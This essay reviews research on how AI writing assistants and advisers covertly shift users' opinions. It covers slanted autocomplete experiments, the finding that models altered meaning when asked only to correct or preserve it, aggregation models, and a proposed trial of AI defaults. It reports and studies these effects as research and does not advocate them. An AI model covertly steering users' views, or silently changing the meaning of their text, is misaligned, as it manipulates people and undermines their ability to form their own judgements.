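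The split between people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant is also approximate. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. The assistants affected these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people whose minds the assistant changed may have forgotten their earlier view and been counted as having agreed with the assistant all along.

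### What a strong slant leaves unknown

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant to test whether latent persuasion was possible at all. The assistants people normally use are less one-sided. Suppose one offers 55 favourable sentences for every 45 unfavourable ones. That gap is 10 points, compared with at least 80 for complete sentences in the experiment. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the gap, which nobody has tested, a d of 0.2 becomes 0.025, even smaller than the effect of hidden argument in the basic-income trial. Jakesch and colleagues point out that their estimate could also be too low for everyday use, because their participants used the assistant once and people use real ones repeatedly.

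The study had no group with a neutral assistant, but the assistants' slant still explains the changes in people's views much better than merely having an assistant does. Merely having one would have pushed both groups with an assistant in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions by almost equal amounts. The missing group matters more for the question of defaults, because the experiment can't show how an ordinary assistant's suggestions would affect people compared with no suggestions.

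The study also covered only one topic, on which people were fairly open-minded. Simon and Altay would expect views to shift less on a question that divides the parties. Jakesch and colleagues did not survey the participants again later, but they thought the change was probably temporary, and no greater than what people ordinarily experience from advertising.

### The follow-up in 2026

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four of the first study's five authors, addressed some of these limits in a March 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. This account of the paper relies on press reports, which do not include margins of error. The fullest is Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, on the psychology news site PsyPost.

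The first of the paper's two experiments had 1,485 participants, who wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and others had a GPT-3.5 assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. People who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect.

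On such a scale, answers to a divisive question usually have a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points. If that was true here, the effect was roughly 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations, which is larger than in 2023 and about the same as the effect of the openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they did not rely on people's memories of their earlier views. People with a slanted assistant moved towards its side, while people without one did not move. The result therefore no longer depends on a single topic, and many Americans have settled views on one of the topics, the death penalty. However, the slant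 was again deliberate, and the experiments measured only short-term effects.

Most people again failed to notice the slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, as similar warnings have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the slant before the writing task and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

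That may be slightly too strong. The second experiment divided about 1,100 people among at least four groups, so it could easily have missed a partial reduction. The reports also describe the warning differently. Dolan says it explicitly mentioned the tool's bias, while Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standing reminder that it can make mistakes, which most users no longer read.

A warning reduced ChatGPT's influence in the experiment on perceived political bias, but there the chatbot argued openly, so participants could discount its arguments. It is less clear what a writer should do with a warning about autocomplete, because she has already read a suggestion by the time she rejects it.

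### Why suggested words might change a mind

Jakesch and colleagues considered three explanations. The assistant may have given people information or arguments they had not thought of. People may have gone along with it out of social pressure, as they might with a knowledgeable colleague. Or people may have inferred their opinion from what they had written. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly by observing what they do. A person who has just written four sentences in praise of social media may conclude that she likes it.

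The researchers also checked whether paid participants accepted the suggestions to finish sooner. The effect on the posts was largest among people who took less than 160 seconds, at 0.38 on a scale from −1 to +1, but it was still 0.20 (0.34 standard deviations) among those who took four to six minutes. Haste therefore can't account for all of the effect, although participants chose how long to spend, so slow and fast writers may have differed in other ways.

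Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new information was the whole explanation, because the posts already differed in the first sentence. If arguments had gradually convinced people, the gap should have grown as they wrote. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since a writer may have accepted some of the model's words in her first sentence before she believed any of them. The finding also concerns only the posts, so it doesn't show why people later gave different answers in the survey.

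The fixed list in the follow-up is a better test of whether information explains the shift in views. The list also contained the model's arguments but changed people's views less than the assistant did, so something about writing with the assistant must add to the effect. It could be the act of writing or just attention, since people may skim a list once, whereas the suggestions appeared at every pause.

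There is little evidence for social pressure. Participants did think the assistant had expertise, and people often defer to experts. But the study presented it as a tool without a name or personality, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

Self-perception fits the finding that the assistant had the most influence on people who accepted many suggestions. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more, so their opinions may partly explain why they accepted them. About 30% of the people with an assistant in the first follow-up experiment accepted no suggestions, yet Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them too. They can't have inferred a view from suggestions they didn't accept, but they could have inferred it from their own sentences if the suggestions had changed what they wrote about.

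### Suggestions as an agenda

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found signs of that. The team, which overlaps with the earlier ones, had 19 people write with a slanted assistant and interviewed them immediately afterwards. During the interview, the researchers replayed the writing session on screen and paused at each suggestion to ask what the person had been thinking.

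Many participants said the assistant interrupted them. When they paused to think, a sentence appeared, and they began to judge it instead of finishing their own thought. One trained writer started typing as fast as he could to avoid pauses that would trigger suggestions. Others were glad of the help, and one said that after about four sentences he had begun pressing the tab key to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for deciding whether one agrees with a suggested sentence instead of working out what one thinks about the subject.

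People with this second question in mind accepted many suggestions. They often kept a suggestion because they did not disagree with it, then added an example from their own life. Those who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so they still wrote about the assistant's topic. They felt in control because they could delete anything, but they could not control which ideas the assistant offered them.

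To see whether this happened on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and posts from 1,291 writing sessions in the 2023 experiment into 20 topics. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it. When Bhat and colleagues left out all the text writers had accepted from the assistant, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

These ratios overstate the assistant's influence because it continued what people had already written. Someone who had started writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying, so some of the influence ran from the writer to the assistant. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups is safer. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, and people with the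 favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote unaided.

On average, people accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a session that lasted just over four, so reading them evidently took up some of the time saved on typing.

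Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting and quote Cohen's remark about the press. In the weighted sum from the first section, a suggestion about loneliness adds a consideration the writer might not have thought of, and writing two sentences about it probably increases its weight. This would also explain how people who accepted no suggestions could change their overall judgement. Williams-Ceci mentions a similar idea, biased scanning, in which arguments for one side become easier to recall, but says her experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. No one asked participants how important they thought loneliness was, so the evidence so far concerns which topics the essays covered, not which ones their writers considered important.

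### Independent tests

No independent team seems to have repeated the attitude test. The closest study, *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), tested single-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. In it, 414 people wrote short stories, either unaided or with suggestions that matched or opposed common stereotypes. For instance, the keyboard might always suggest "he" for a doctor, or always "she". The table shows the ratio of stories that made the character a man to stories that made the character a woman.

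| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions matching the stereotype | Suggestions opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Suggestions that matched the stereotype had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that they have none, because there was little room for one. Without any suggestions, about 94% of the presidents whose gender was clear were already men. The rise in the ratio of men to women from 14.7 to 34.3 looks large only because a few more or fewer stories about women can change the ratio a great deal.

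Suggestions that opposed the stereotype changed the stories, but men still outnumbered women because people overrode these suggestions more often. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if 26.3% of the suggestions made a detective a woman, the real share in the United States, only 17.7% of the stories would do so. An assistant therefore has only a partial effect when it opposes a writer's strong habit, as the sceptics would expect.

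These results concern the stories rather than what the writers came to believe, so they are weak evidence about latent persuasion either way. The suggestions were also only one word long, and earlier research had found that longer suggestions have more influence.

### Assistants without hidden instructions

Other researchers have studied ordinary assistants that nobody had told to take a side. These assistants are closer to how AI advisers behave by default, but the researchers measured what people wrote, not what they came to believe.

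In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them a chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. About half used it lightly or not at all. Among the 27 who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who had no chatbot. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the other participants were with theirs.

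The chatbot may not have caused this sizeable difference. The 27 had chosen to rely on it, and people with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be the most likely to let a chatbot write their essay. A language model also judged which essays were neutral. In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by having three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 and comparing the results with the students' own revisions. All three models changed the meaning more than the students had, and in a common direction. In one example, a model asked only to correct the grammar of an essay against self-driving cars added that America should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages".

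*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study. In its main part, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it in only 23% of cases. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, most often because they felt it expressed their opinion better.

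Readers who did not know who had written each paragraph judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points) than the same people seemed in paragraphs they wrote themselves. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme.

Here too, warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues tested this by showing some of a further 669 writers a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Choosing among several drafts to keep closer to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by more than half. But people then preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to use this method.

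Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays written with AI were more neutral, while Röttger and colleagues found that paragraphs written with AI sounded more extreme. This is probably because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, which it then stated more forcefully. Someone who just asks a chatbot for an essay on money and happiness gives it no position to exaggerate. Such exaggeration would push supporters and opponents of a policy apart without moving the average, unlike the one-directional influence that Jakesch and colleagues produced.

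*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) did find influence in one direction. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where the research took place, several models altered the direction of people's posts on contested topics, even when instructed to preserve the meaning, and tended to favour the same positions.

### When other people read the result

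Jakesch and colleagues expected latent persuasion to affect a writer's readers as well as the writer. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 7,996 new readers. Paragraphs written with AI shifted the readers' views 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. Where the AI had changed the impression of the writer only a little, the paragraphs written with AI were not significantly more persuasive.

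Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what such influence could add up to. It is a variant of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly adjust their opinion to what others express but never entirely give up their original view. In a simple version,

new opinion = (1 − a) × original opinion + a × average opinion the person reads

where a, between 0 and 1, is how much weight people give to others. Now suppose that everyone writes with AI, and that it shifts each message by the same small amount, δ. Once opinions settle, everyone ends up further in that direction by

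a × δ ÷ (1 − a)

The first round of reading moves people by *a* × δ. They then write from their new opinion, the AI shifts that too, and each further round moves them *a* times as far as the one before. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, a shift (δ) of 0.02 per message eventually moves everyone by 0.02 if *a* is 0.5, and by 0.08 if *a* is 0.8.

A shift too small to notice in any one message could therefore have a larger effect on a whole population, particularly if people care a lot about what others think. But the simple version assumes that every message passes through an assistant with the same slant and that readers never discount what they read. The result also depends heavily on a, the weight people give to others' views, which is hard to measure outside a model. If that weight is 0.2, the final shift is a quarter of the original, and the effect fades as it spreads.

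## Whether the other channels are larger, and whether they can be measured

Researchers can use a model to calculate what small shifts in opinion would add up to, but they need experiments to measure the shifts. Experiments so far support one of the two claims in the wrong-channel argument much better than the other.

Jakesch and colleagues' co-writing study, its 2026 follow-up, and Shu and colleagues' summary study combined an unusual treatment with ordinary attitude questions. All three found effects, which supports the claim about delivery, that a text or tool can change opinions without openly arguing for anything.

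These results don't support the claim about outcomes, and they count against its strongest version. Ordinary attitude questions picked up the effect of selection and suggestion, which they would have missed if the only effect were to change people's priorities in ways that cancel out across a group. Earlier persuasion trials didn't test this kind of treatment, but their questionnaires could have detected its effects.

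### Priorities and standards of judgement

To test the claim about outcomes, researchers have to measure how important people find an issue or how much weight they give a consideration. The New Haven newscast experiments and the trial of X's feed included such measures. So did an experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla describe in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid a random selection of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN, typically for seven hours a week over four weeks. They quizzed the viewers on the programmes to check that they had watched. Compared with an unpaid control group, these viewers gave much less importance to the issues Fox emphasised. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points, and their votes did not detectably change.

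The viewers' factual beliefs and their opinion of Trump also changed, so a researcher using an ordinary attitude survey would have found an effect, while one who asked only about votes would not have. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern on X, where priorities and opinions shifted by similar amounts. In both trials, selection changed priorities and also opinions that persuasion researchers routinely measure.

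None of the experiments on AI advisers covered so far asked about priorities. The nearest evidence concerns a simpler kind of standard. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. After each answer, people saw the response of an AI system that called about 65% of the sets sad, although only half were. Before seeing its responses, the 50 participants called 49.9% of the sets sad. In the last block of trials with the system, they called 61.4% sad.

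Participants gave these answers before seeing the system's view of each set of faces, so they weren't copying it. They had apparently changed their idea of what a sad group of faces looks like, even though the system had never argued for a particular idea. However, they had answered the same kind of question 300 times in a row. People may not learn a general lesson from an adviser that favours cost over safety, because it does so across very different questions.

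### Comparing the sizes

The table puts the main results in standard deviations.

| Influence | Outcome | Size of effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of political advertising | Opinion of Donald Trump | at most 0.024 | Allcott and colleagues |
| Eight weeks of hidden argument by a chatbot | Support for basic income | 0.034 | Velez and colleagues |
| One openly persuasive AI conversation | Support for basic income | 0.36 | Velez and colleagues |
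| Two default AI summaries instead of Wikipedia | Views on related issues | 0.14 | Shu and colleagues |
| A slanted AI summary on a search page | Attitude to a product or practice | 0.25 to 0.27 | Xu and colleagues |
| One post written with a slanted assistant | View of social media | 0.19 to 0.22 | Jakesch and colleagues |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed | Policy priorities | 0.11 | Gauthier and colleagues |

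The standard deviation, and therefore d, depends on who took part, so the order here, with open argument at the top and advertising at the bottom, may not be a true ranking. The Fox viewers' rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. The standard deviation might be 40 in a sample of Americans from both parties, which would make d 0.075, but only 20 among people who mostly admire Trump, which would make it 0.15.

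Noisy questions also make effects look smaller. If half the variance in people's answers is noise, a true effect of 0.3 appears as about 0.21 (0.3 × √0.5). Jakesch and colleagues relied mainly on one question, and the score for priorities in the X trial could take only four values. So the similar effects measured on priorities and opinions on X don't prove that the underlying changes were equally large.

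The studies also differ in their doses and comparison groups. People on Facebook saw a few advertisements a day among many other posts, while people in the basic-income trial gave the chatbot their full attention. Shu and colleagues compared the AI with Wikipedia, Jakesch and colleagues with no assistance, and Velez and colleagues with an ordinary chatbot. Most of the larger effects come from surveys taken within minutes of the treatment.

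Hölbling and colleagues had similar trouble when they compared AI persuaders with human ones. They found that differences in models, tasks and measures made results "rarely comparable across studies". Some researchers had asked people how effective a message seemed, which can overstate how much it changes their minds. Even among the 12 estimates that Hölbling and colleagues kept, chance would not explain about 76% of the variation.

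Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. In the basic-income trial, open argument had about ten times the effect of hidden argument. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, a deliberate liberal slant had about twice the effect of the default. Together, these results suggest that trying to persuade people works better than not trying or trying discreetly. But neither study made the comparison the two sides need, between an open argument and a default on the same subject.

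Even a perfect comparison would give different answers for different people. In the weighted sum from the first section, shifting weight between two considerations has more effect the further apart a person's ratings of them are. The transport official rates the bridge sensors +2 on cost and −1 on safety, so moving 0.1 of weight from cost to safety lowers her judgement by 0.3. To lower it as much by persuasion, an adviser would have to cut her cost rating by half a point, since cost has a weight of 0.6. If a colleague rates the sensors +2 on cost and +1.5 on safety, the same shift lowers his judgement by only 0.05.

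Agenda-setting and priming should therefore most affect people who see strong points on both sides, and hardly affect people who think an option is good or bad in every respect. This supports the sceptics' case about elections, because a loyal party supporter tends to prefer her candidate on almost every issue, but it gives less support to their case about bridges.

*Don't Panic Yet* uses the sceptics' phrase "smaller, indirect effects" in a contrast with the old "hypodermic needle" model, in which the media inject opinions directly into a passive public. The effects of agenda-setting and framing are certainly smaller than that model implies. But the sentence doesn't compare them with the effects of actual advertisements, so citing it as proof that they are even smaller than those overstates what it shows.

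On the evidence here, a default summary can shift loosely held opinions more than weeks of advertising shifted opinions of a famous candidate, but less than a good open argument shifted opinions of basic income. This is far from showing that AI advisers influence people mainly through their defaults. Still, the effect is too large for sceptics to dismiss, particularly because every consultation involves a default, while few people ask an adviser to argue with them.

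### What it means that people do not notice

People can fail to notice an influence because it is small, but reports on the co-writing studies often make the influence sound powerful by emphasizing how few people noticed the slant.

In Glickman and Sharot's second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right, working in turn with three algorithms. One was accurate, one was erratic, and one was biased, overestimating the share by about 25 percentage points. After working with the biased algorithm, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher, relative to the true share, than at the start. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. So they misjudged the biased algorithm's influence, but it amounted to about a twelfth of that algorithm's error.

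The figures on co-writing are hard to interpret because most of the people who reported no influence could have been right. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who called social media good for society by ten percentage points, so as few as ten people in every hundred may have changed their answer. A larger share of the people with an assistant, between a fifth and a third, said it had inspired or changed their thinking.

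Nobody can check whether an assistant changed a particular user's answer, because neither she nor the researchers can know what she would have said without it. Researchers can estimate the average effect on a group by randomly assigning who uses the assistant, but they can't tell whose answers it changed.

People also tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, a well-documented bias called the "third-person effect". Simon and Altay use it to explain why so many people fear that AI will mislead the public, but it is an equally good reason to distrust users who report that AI has not influenced them. When asked directly about influence, one of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said "I don't think [I was influenced]", which is weak evidence either way.

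Asking about bias also prompts participants who had not thought about it to start looking for it, which creates some of the awareness that researchers want to measure. It might be better to pay users for correctly guessing which side their assistant favoured. With two sides, users who don't know will be right about half the time. If a share k of users know and the rest guess, the share of correct answers will be k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so a score of 60% would mean that about 20% knew.

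Awareness matters mainly because it affects whether people can correct for an influence. Hölbling and colleagues describe the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or reinterpret the message. Someone who thinks she is only getting help with a letter has no reason to do either.

But awareness may not be enough. Warnings did not reduce the effect of slanted autocomplete, and the few people who noticed biased search rankings in Epstein and Robertson's earlier work shifted more than the rest. To correct for a slant, a person needs to know its direction and roughly its size. If the official reads on a label that her adviser "may be biased", she can't tell whether to worry more about cracks or about money.

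A second source may help her more than a label would. The Fox viewers who watched CNN became 0.20 standard deviations more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. They had presumably seen stories on CNN that they knew Fox had left out.

### How long the effects last

Researchers have followed up on open persuasion by AI more than on anything else in the table. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size each month, about 1% would remain after five months. But in their 2026 experiments, 14% remained after five to ten months, with a margin of error from about 3% to 26%. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts for a long time.

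Two smaller studies followed people for two weeks after they discussed moral questions with a chatbot. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a chatbot that favoured duties and rules with one that favoured the best overall consequences. The shift towards duty had partly faded after two weeks, while the shift towards consequences had not significantly changed. Each group had only about 60 people, so this difference may be due to chance.

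In the other, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people moved further in the chatbot's direction than they did with a neutral chatbot, by 0.107 on an index of persuasion. Two weeks later the difference was 0.128. The second result was barely statistically significant, in a sample of about 45 people from which the researchers had removed two outliers. It is some evidence that the effect doesn't fade quickly, but not that it grows.

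Agenda-setting and framing effects do not seem to last longer than this. Iyengar and colleagues measured the effect on their New Haven viewers only a day later, the extra posts in King and colleagues' trial stopped within a week, and the frames in Chong and Druckman's experiments faded over days or weeks. Broockman and Kalla first surveyed their viewers three days after the payments ended and found the effects still present. But most of the viewers then stopped watching CNN, and the changes in their opinions faded within about two months.

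So defenders of the wrong-channel argument can't assume that quiet influences affect people more deeply than open ones. A better argument is that an adviser repeats its emphasis whenever someone asks a relevant question, while a campaign has to pay for every repetition. Simon and Altay, who doubt the power of repetition, point out that repeating a claim does not make people believe it more if they distrust the source. But people often trust a writing assistant. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 84% of those who agreed with the assistant, and many of those who disagreed, thought it knowledgeable.

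An influence can also outlast its cause by changing what people do next, as when X users kept following the activists they had found through the algorithm. Habits of judgement may also carry over, at least briefly. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people sorted images of tissue samples with an AI system that always misread one type of sample. When they sorted samples without it immediately afterwards, they made the same mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still have made it the next day.

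No co-writing study has followed up with its participants, although surveying them again a month later would be inexpensive. A second survey would also help address the worry that participants said what they thought the researchers wanted, since few would keep that up for weeks. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, as self-perception theory suggests, showing half of them their old post before the survey might revive the effect.

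### Whether the argument can be refuted

Sceptics fairly object that when a trial finds a small effect, proponents of the wrong-channel argument can always reply that the real influence was elsewhere, or too slow or subtle for the trial to detect. We can't learn anything about AI advisers from an argument that is compatible with every possible result.

The history of agenda-setting suggests that these other channels can be measured if researchers ask the right questions. Cohen had no measurements to support his remark about the press, and its influence was hard to see while researchers asked about votes. McCombs and Shaw, and later Iyengar and colleagues, measured it by asking about priorities instead.

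This reply gives the argument only limited support, because finding that one neglected influence was real doesn't show that another is. Later studies also supported a more modest version of Cohen's claim, since they found a much looser match between the news and the public's priorities than the first study, in Chapel Hill, had found. If the same thing happens with AI advisers, researchers will find a real but moderate and uneven influence.

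The complaint applies to anyone who talks about hidden influence without saying how to measure it. It applies much less to someone who predicts, for example, that officials who use one adviser will list different options from officials who use another. Sceptics should also say beforehand which experiment would satisfy them, because they too have a reply for every result. They can attribute a large effect to paid participants, forced attention or a survey that came too soon. Some of these objections are good, as the fading of AI persuasion shows.

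### A trial of defaults

A trial that could satisfy both sides would randomly give people advisers with different defaults and follow those people for months. The separate parts of such a trial already exist. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. The study in *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four AI models and had them discuss a fixed topic with it over four weeks. Each model has its own defaults, so this comes close to randomising them, but the study measured persuasion. The X trial measured priorities and recorded what some users saw.

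Suppose researchers recruit people who work on local transport and divide them into four groups for six months. Three groups get a free AI adviser. When a question doesn't specify an order, the first group's adviser puts cost first by default and the second group's puts safety first. The third group gets the adviser as its developer ships it, and the fourth gets no adviser. All the answers are accurate, and people ask whatever they like. The researchers keep a sample of the answers to check that the defaults changed the order in practice.

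They would then measure what persuasion trials usually leave out:

- **Issues.** They ask people which problems the department should deal with first, without offering a list.
- **Options.** They describe a problem, such as an ageing bridge, and ask people to write down every solution they would consider.
- **Weights.** They have people choose between pairs of plans that differ in cost and in the number of cracks they would miss. If one group accepts eight missed cracks to save £1 million and another accepts only five, the first gives more weight to cost.
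- **Decisions.** They have people divide a real budget, or record which plans they approve at work.

They would also ask ordinary attitude questions, to see whether these miss anything. Ratings from before the trial would let them detect shifts that cancel out in the average.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, each group needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people, or about 1,600 for a d of 0.1 and 6,300 for a d of 0.05. It would need more if some participants didn't use their assigned adviser. In the X trial, about 85% of participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. If 15% of users ignored their assigned adviser, an effect of 0.1 would shrink to 0.085, and each group would need about 2,200 people. A single town probably doesn't employ that many transport planners, so the researchers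 might have to recruit nationally or study choices that ordinary people make, such as those about pensions.

If the two slanted groups differed by 0.1 standard deviations or more in the issues they named, the options they considered and the decisions they made, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. The evidence would be stronger if the differences lasted for some months after everyone had gone back to the same default. If the groups still answered the ordinary attitude questions alike, the claim about outcomes would be right as well, and many earlier trials would have missed something important.

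The wrong-channel argument would be much weaker if the trial could rule out effects of 0.1 on all of these measures after six months of regular use. Its defenders could still propose that the influence takes years, but they would need evidence. If attitudes moved as much as priorities, weights and options did, only the claim about outcomes would fail, because an ordinary persuasion survey would have been good enough. If people's priorities changed but their decisions did not, "smaller, indirect effects" would be a fair description.

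A test like this raises an ethical problem, because the researchers would be slanting advice on which people base real decisions. Telling participants about the slant would reduce the harm, but would also change what the trial measures. Researchers could instead randomise people among advisers already on the market, since anyone might have chosen any of them. This trial would still show whether the choice of adviser affects people's decisions, but the reason would be harder to identify, because the products differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as emphasis.

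## Whether shared defaults give developers control

Suppose a trial of defaults found that an adviser's ordinary answers moved its users' opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, as GPT-4o's summaries did in the comparison with Wikipedia. Sceptics could still say that a shift of that size changes few minds. Their opponents could reply that an AI company reaches hundreds of millions of people, so a small change in each of them might decide an election. That reply depends on the shifts all going the same way, and even then the developer has control only if it can choose the direction.

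### Why a common lean adds up

Friends have leanings too, but unrelated leanings mostly cancel out when averaged across many people. Suppose 100 people each ask a different friend about bridge sensors, and each friend shifts the asker's view in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the shifts are independent, the average of n shifts has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single shift. For 100 people, that is 0.14 ÷ 10, or 0.014.

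If the 100 people instead ask one adviser that moves everyone by 0.14 towards sensors, the average shift is 0.14. With a million people, the independent shifts average out to about 0.0001, while the shift from the shared adviser is still 0.14. The adviser has no more influence over any one person than a typical friend. So the small effect on each user, which sceptics emphasise, doesn't determine the size of the effect on the total.

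A shift in average opinion matters politically when it moves people across a threshold, such as the one between voting for a proposal and voting against it. If opinion follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations moves about 5.6% of people across a threshold at the median, where opinion is most concentrated, but only about 0.9% across a threshold two standard deviations away. The table shows the effect on support for a proposal. Its last column uses a shift of 0.034, the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument in the basic-income trial.

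| Support before | After a common shift of 0.14 | After a common shift of 0.034 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 45% | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| 30% | 35.0% | 31.2% |
| 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

A lean of 0.14 that reached everyone would turn a proposal with 45% support into a narrow winner. A common lean can therefore change the outcome of close contests, but mostly not of settled questions. The proposal with 2.3% support would still lose, but its number of supporters would grow by more than a third, which might matter to a fringe movement that needs recruits rather than a majority.

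If the slanted answers reach only one voter in ten, the gain at the median falls from 5.6 points to about 0.6. The bell curve is also an approximation, because on a divisive question many people sit at the two ends and fewer are near the line. Velez and colleagues' estimate of votes in an imagined referendum on basic income provides a rough check. Hidden argument gained about 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), which is consistent with the 1.4 points in the table. The single open conversation gained 21 points, but the bell curve allows at most 14 for an effect of 0.36, so the curve can understate a change in votes as well as overstate it.

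Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Each switched vote narrows the margin by two, so 20,000 switchers can overturn a lead of just under 40,000. His claim depends on a margin that small in a state that decides the election. It also depends on slanted advice changing votes, but campaign contact had an average effect of zero on votes in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments.

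The 20,000 figure also counts only the people who switch. On the bell curve, a lean of 0.14 would have to reach about 360,000 evenly divided voters to switch that many, and an effect of 0.034 would have to reach about 1.5 million.

Few conversations give an AI adviser a chance to influence a vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ever discuss voting with Claude is larger, because one person can have many conversations. If the topic came up at random, someone who had 100 conversations before an election would have a 40% chance of at least one about elections or voting (1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰). But the people who raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their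 opinions are the hardest to change. The share of persuadable voters who raise the topic is therefore probably well under 40%, though it could still be many times 0.51%.

### Three networks and one chatbot

Many people will pick up the same lean only if they get it from the same source or from sources that lean alike. American television news once met that condition. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, call the three big networks' evening news an "information commons" because viewers got much the same reports whichever network they chose. The combined audience exceeded 70 million at its peak, and perhaps half of those viewers watched only because the news came before a favourite entertainment programme.

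Cable television and the internet then split this audience. Between 1968 and 2003, network news lost more than 30 million viewers. People who disliked politics could avoid it, and those who cared about it could choose a source that agreed with them. In one experiment that attributed identical headlines to different news organisations, Republicans preferred the stories labelled Fox News, even those on travel or sport.

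Bennett and Iyengar therefore predicted a new era of minimal effects, but only for persuasion. They thought agenda-setting and priming might well survive, because choosing a partisan source changes the tone of coverage more than how much attention a subject gets. The wrong-channel argument rests on a similar distinction.

R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that persuasion includes forming and reinforcing attitudes as well as changing them. They also argued that people who like news they agree with don't necessarily avoid opposing views. Garrett had tracked 727 readers of two partisan news sites for *Echo chambers online?* (2009). They were more likely to open a story that supported their opinion, but only marginally less likely to open one that challenged it.

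Bennett and Iyengar, in *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, answered with a study in which 94% of political blog readers read only one side. They added that the classic effects had depended on large audiences that campaigns could afford to reach repeatedly. The two sides disagreed partly about which readers to study, since people who follow political blogs are unusually committed. Neither side disputed that the old mass audience had shrunk.

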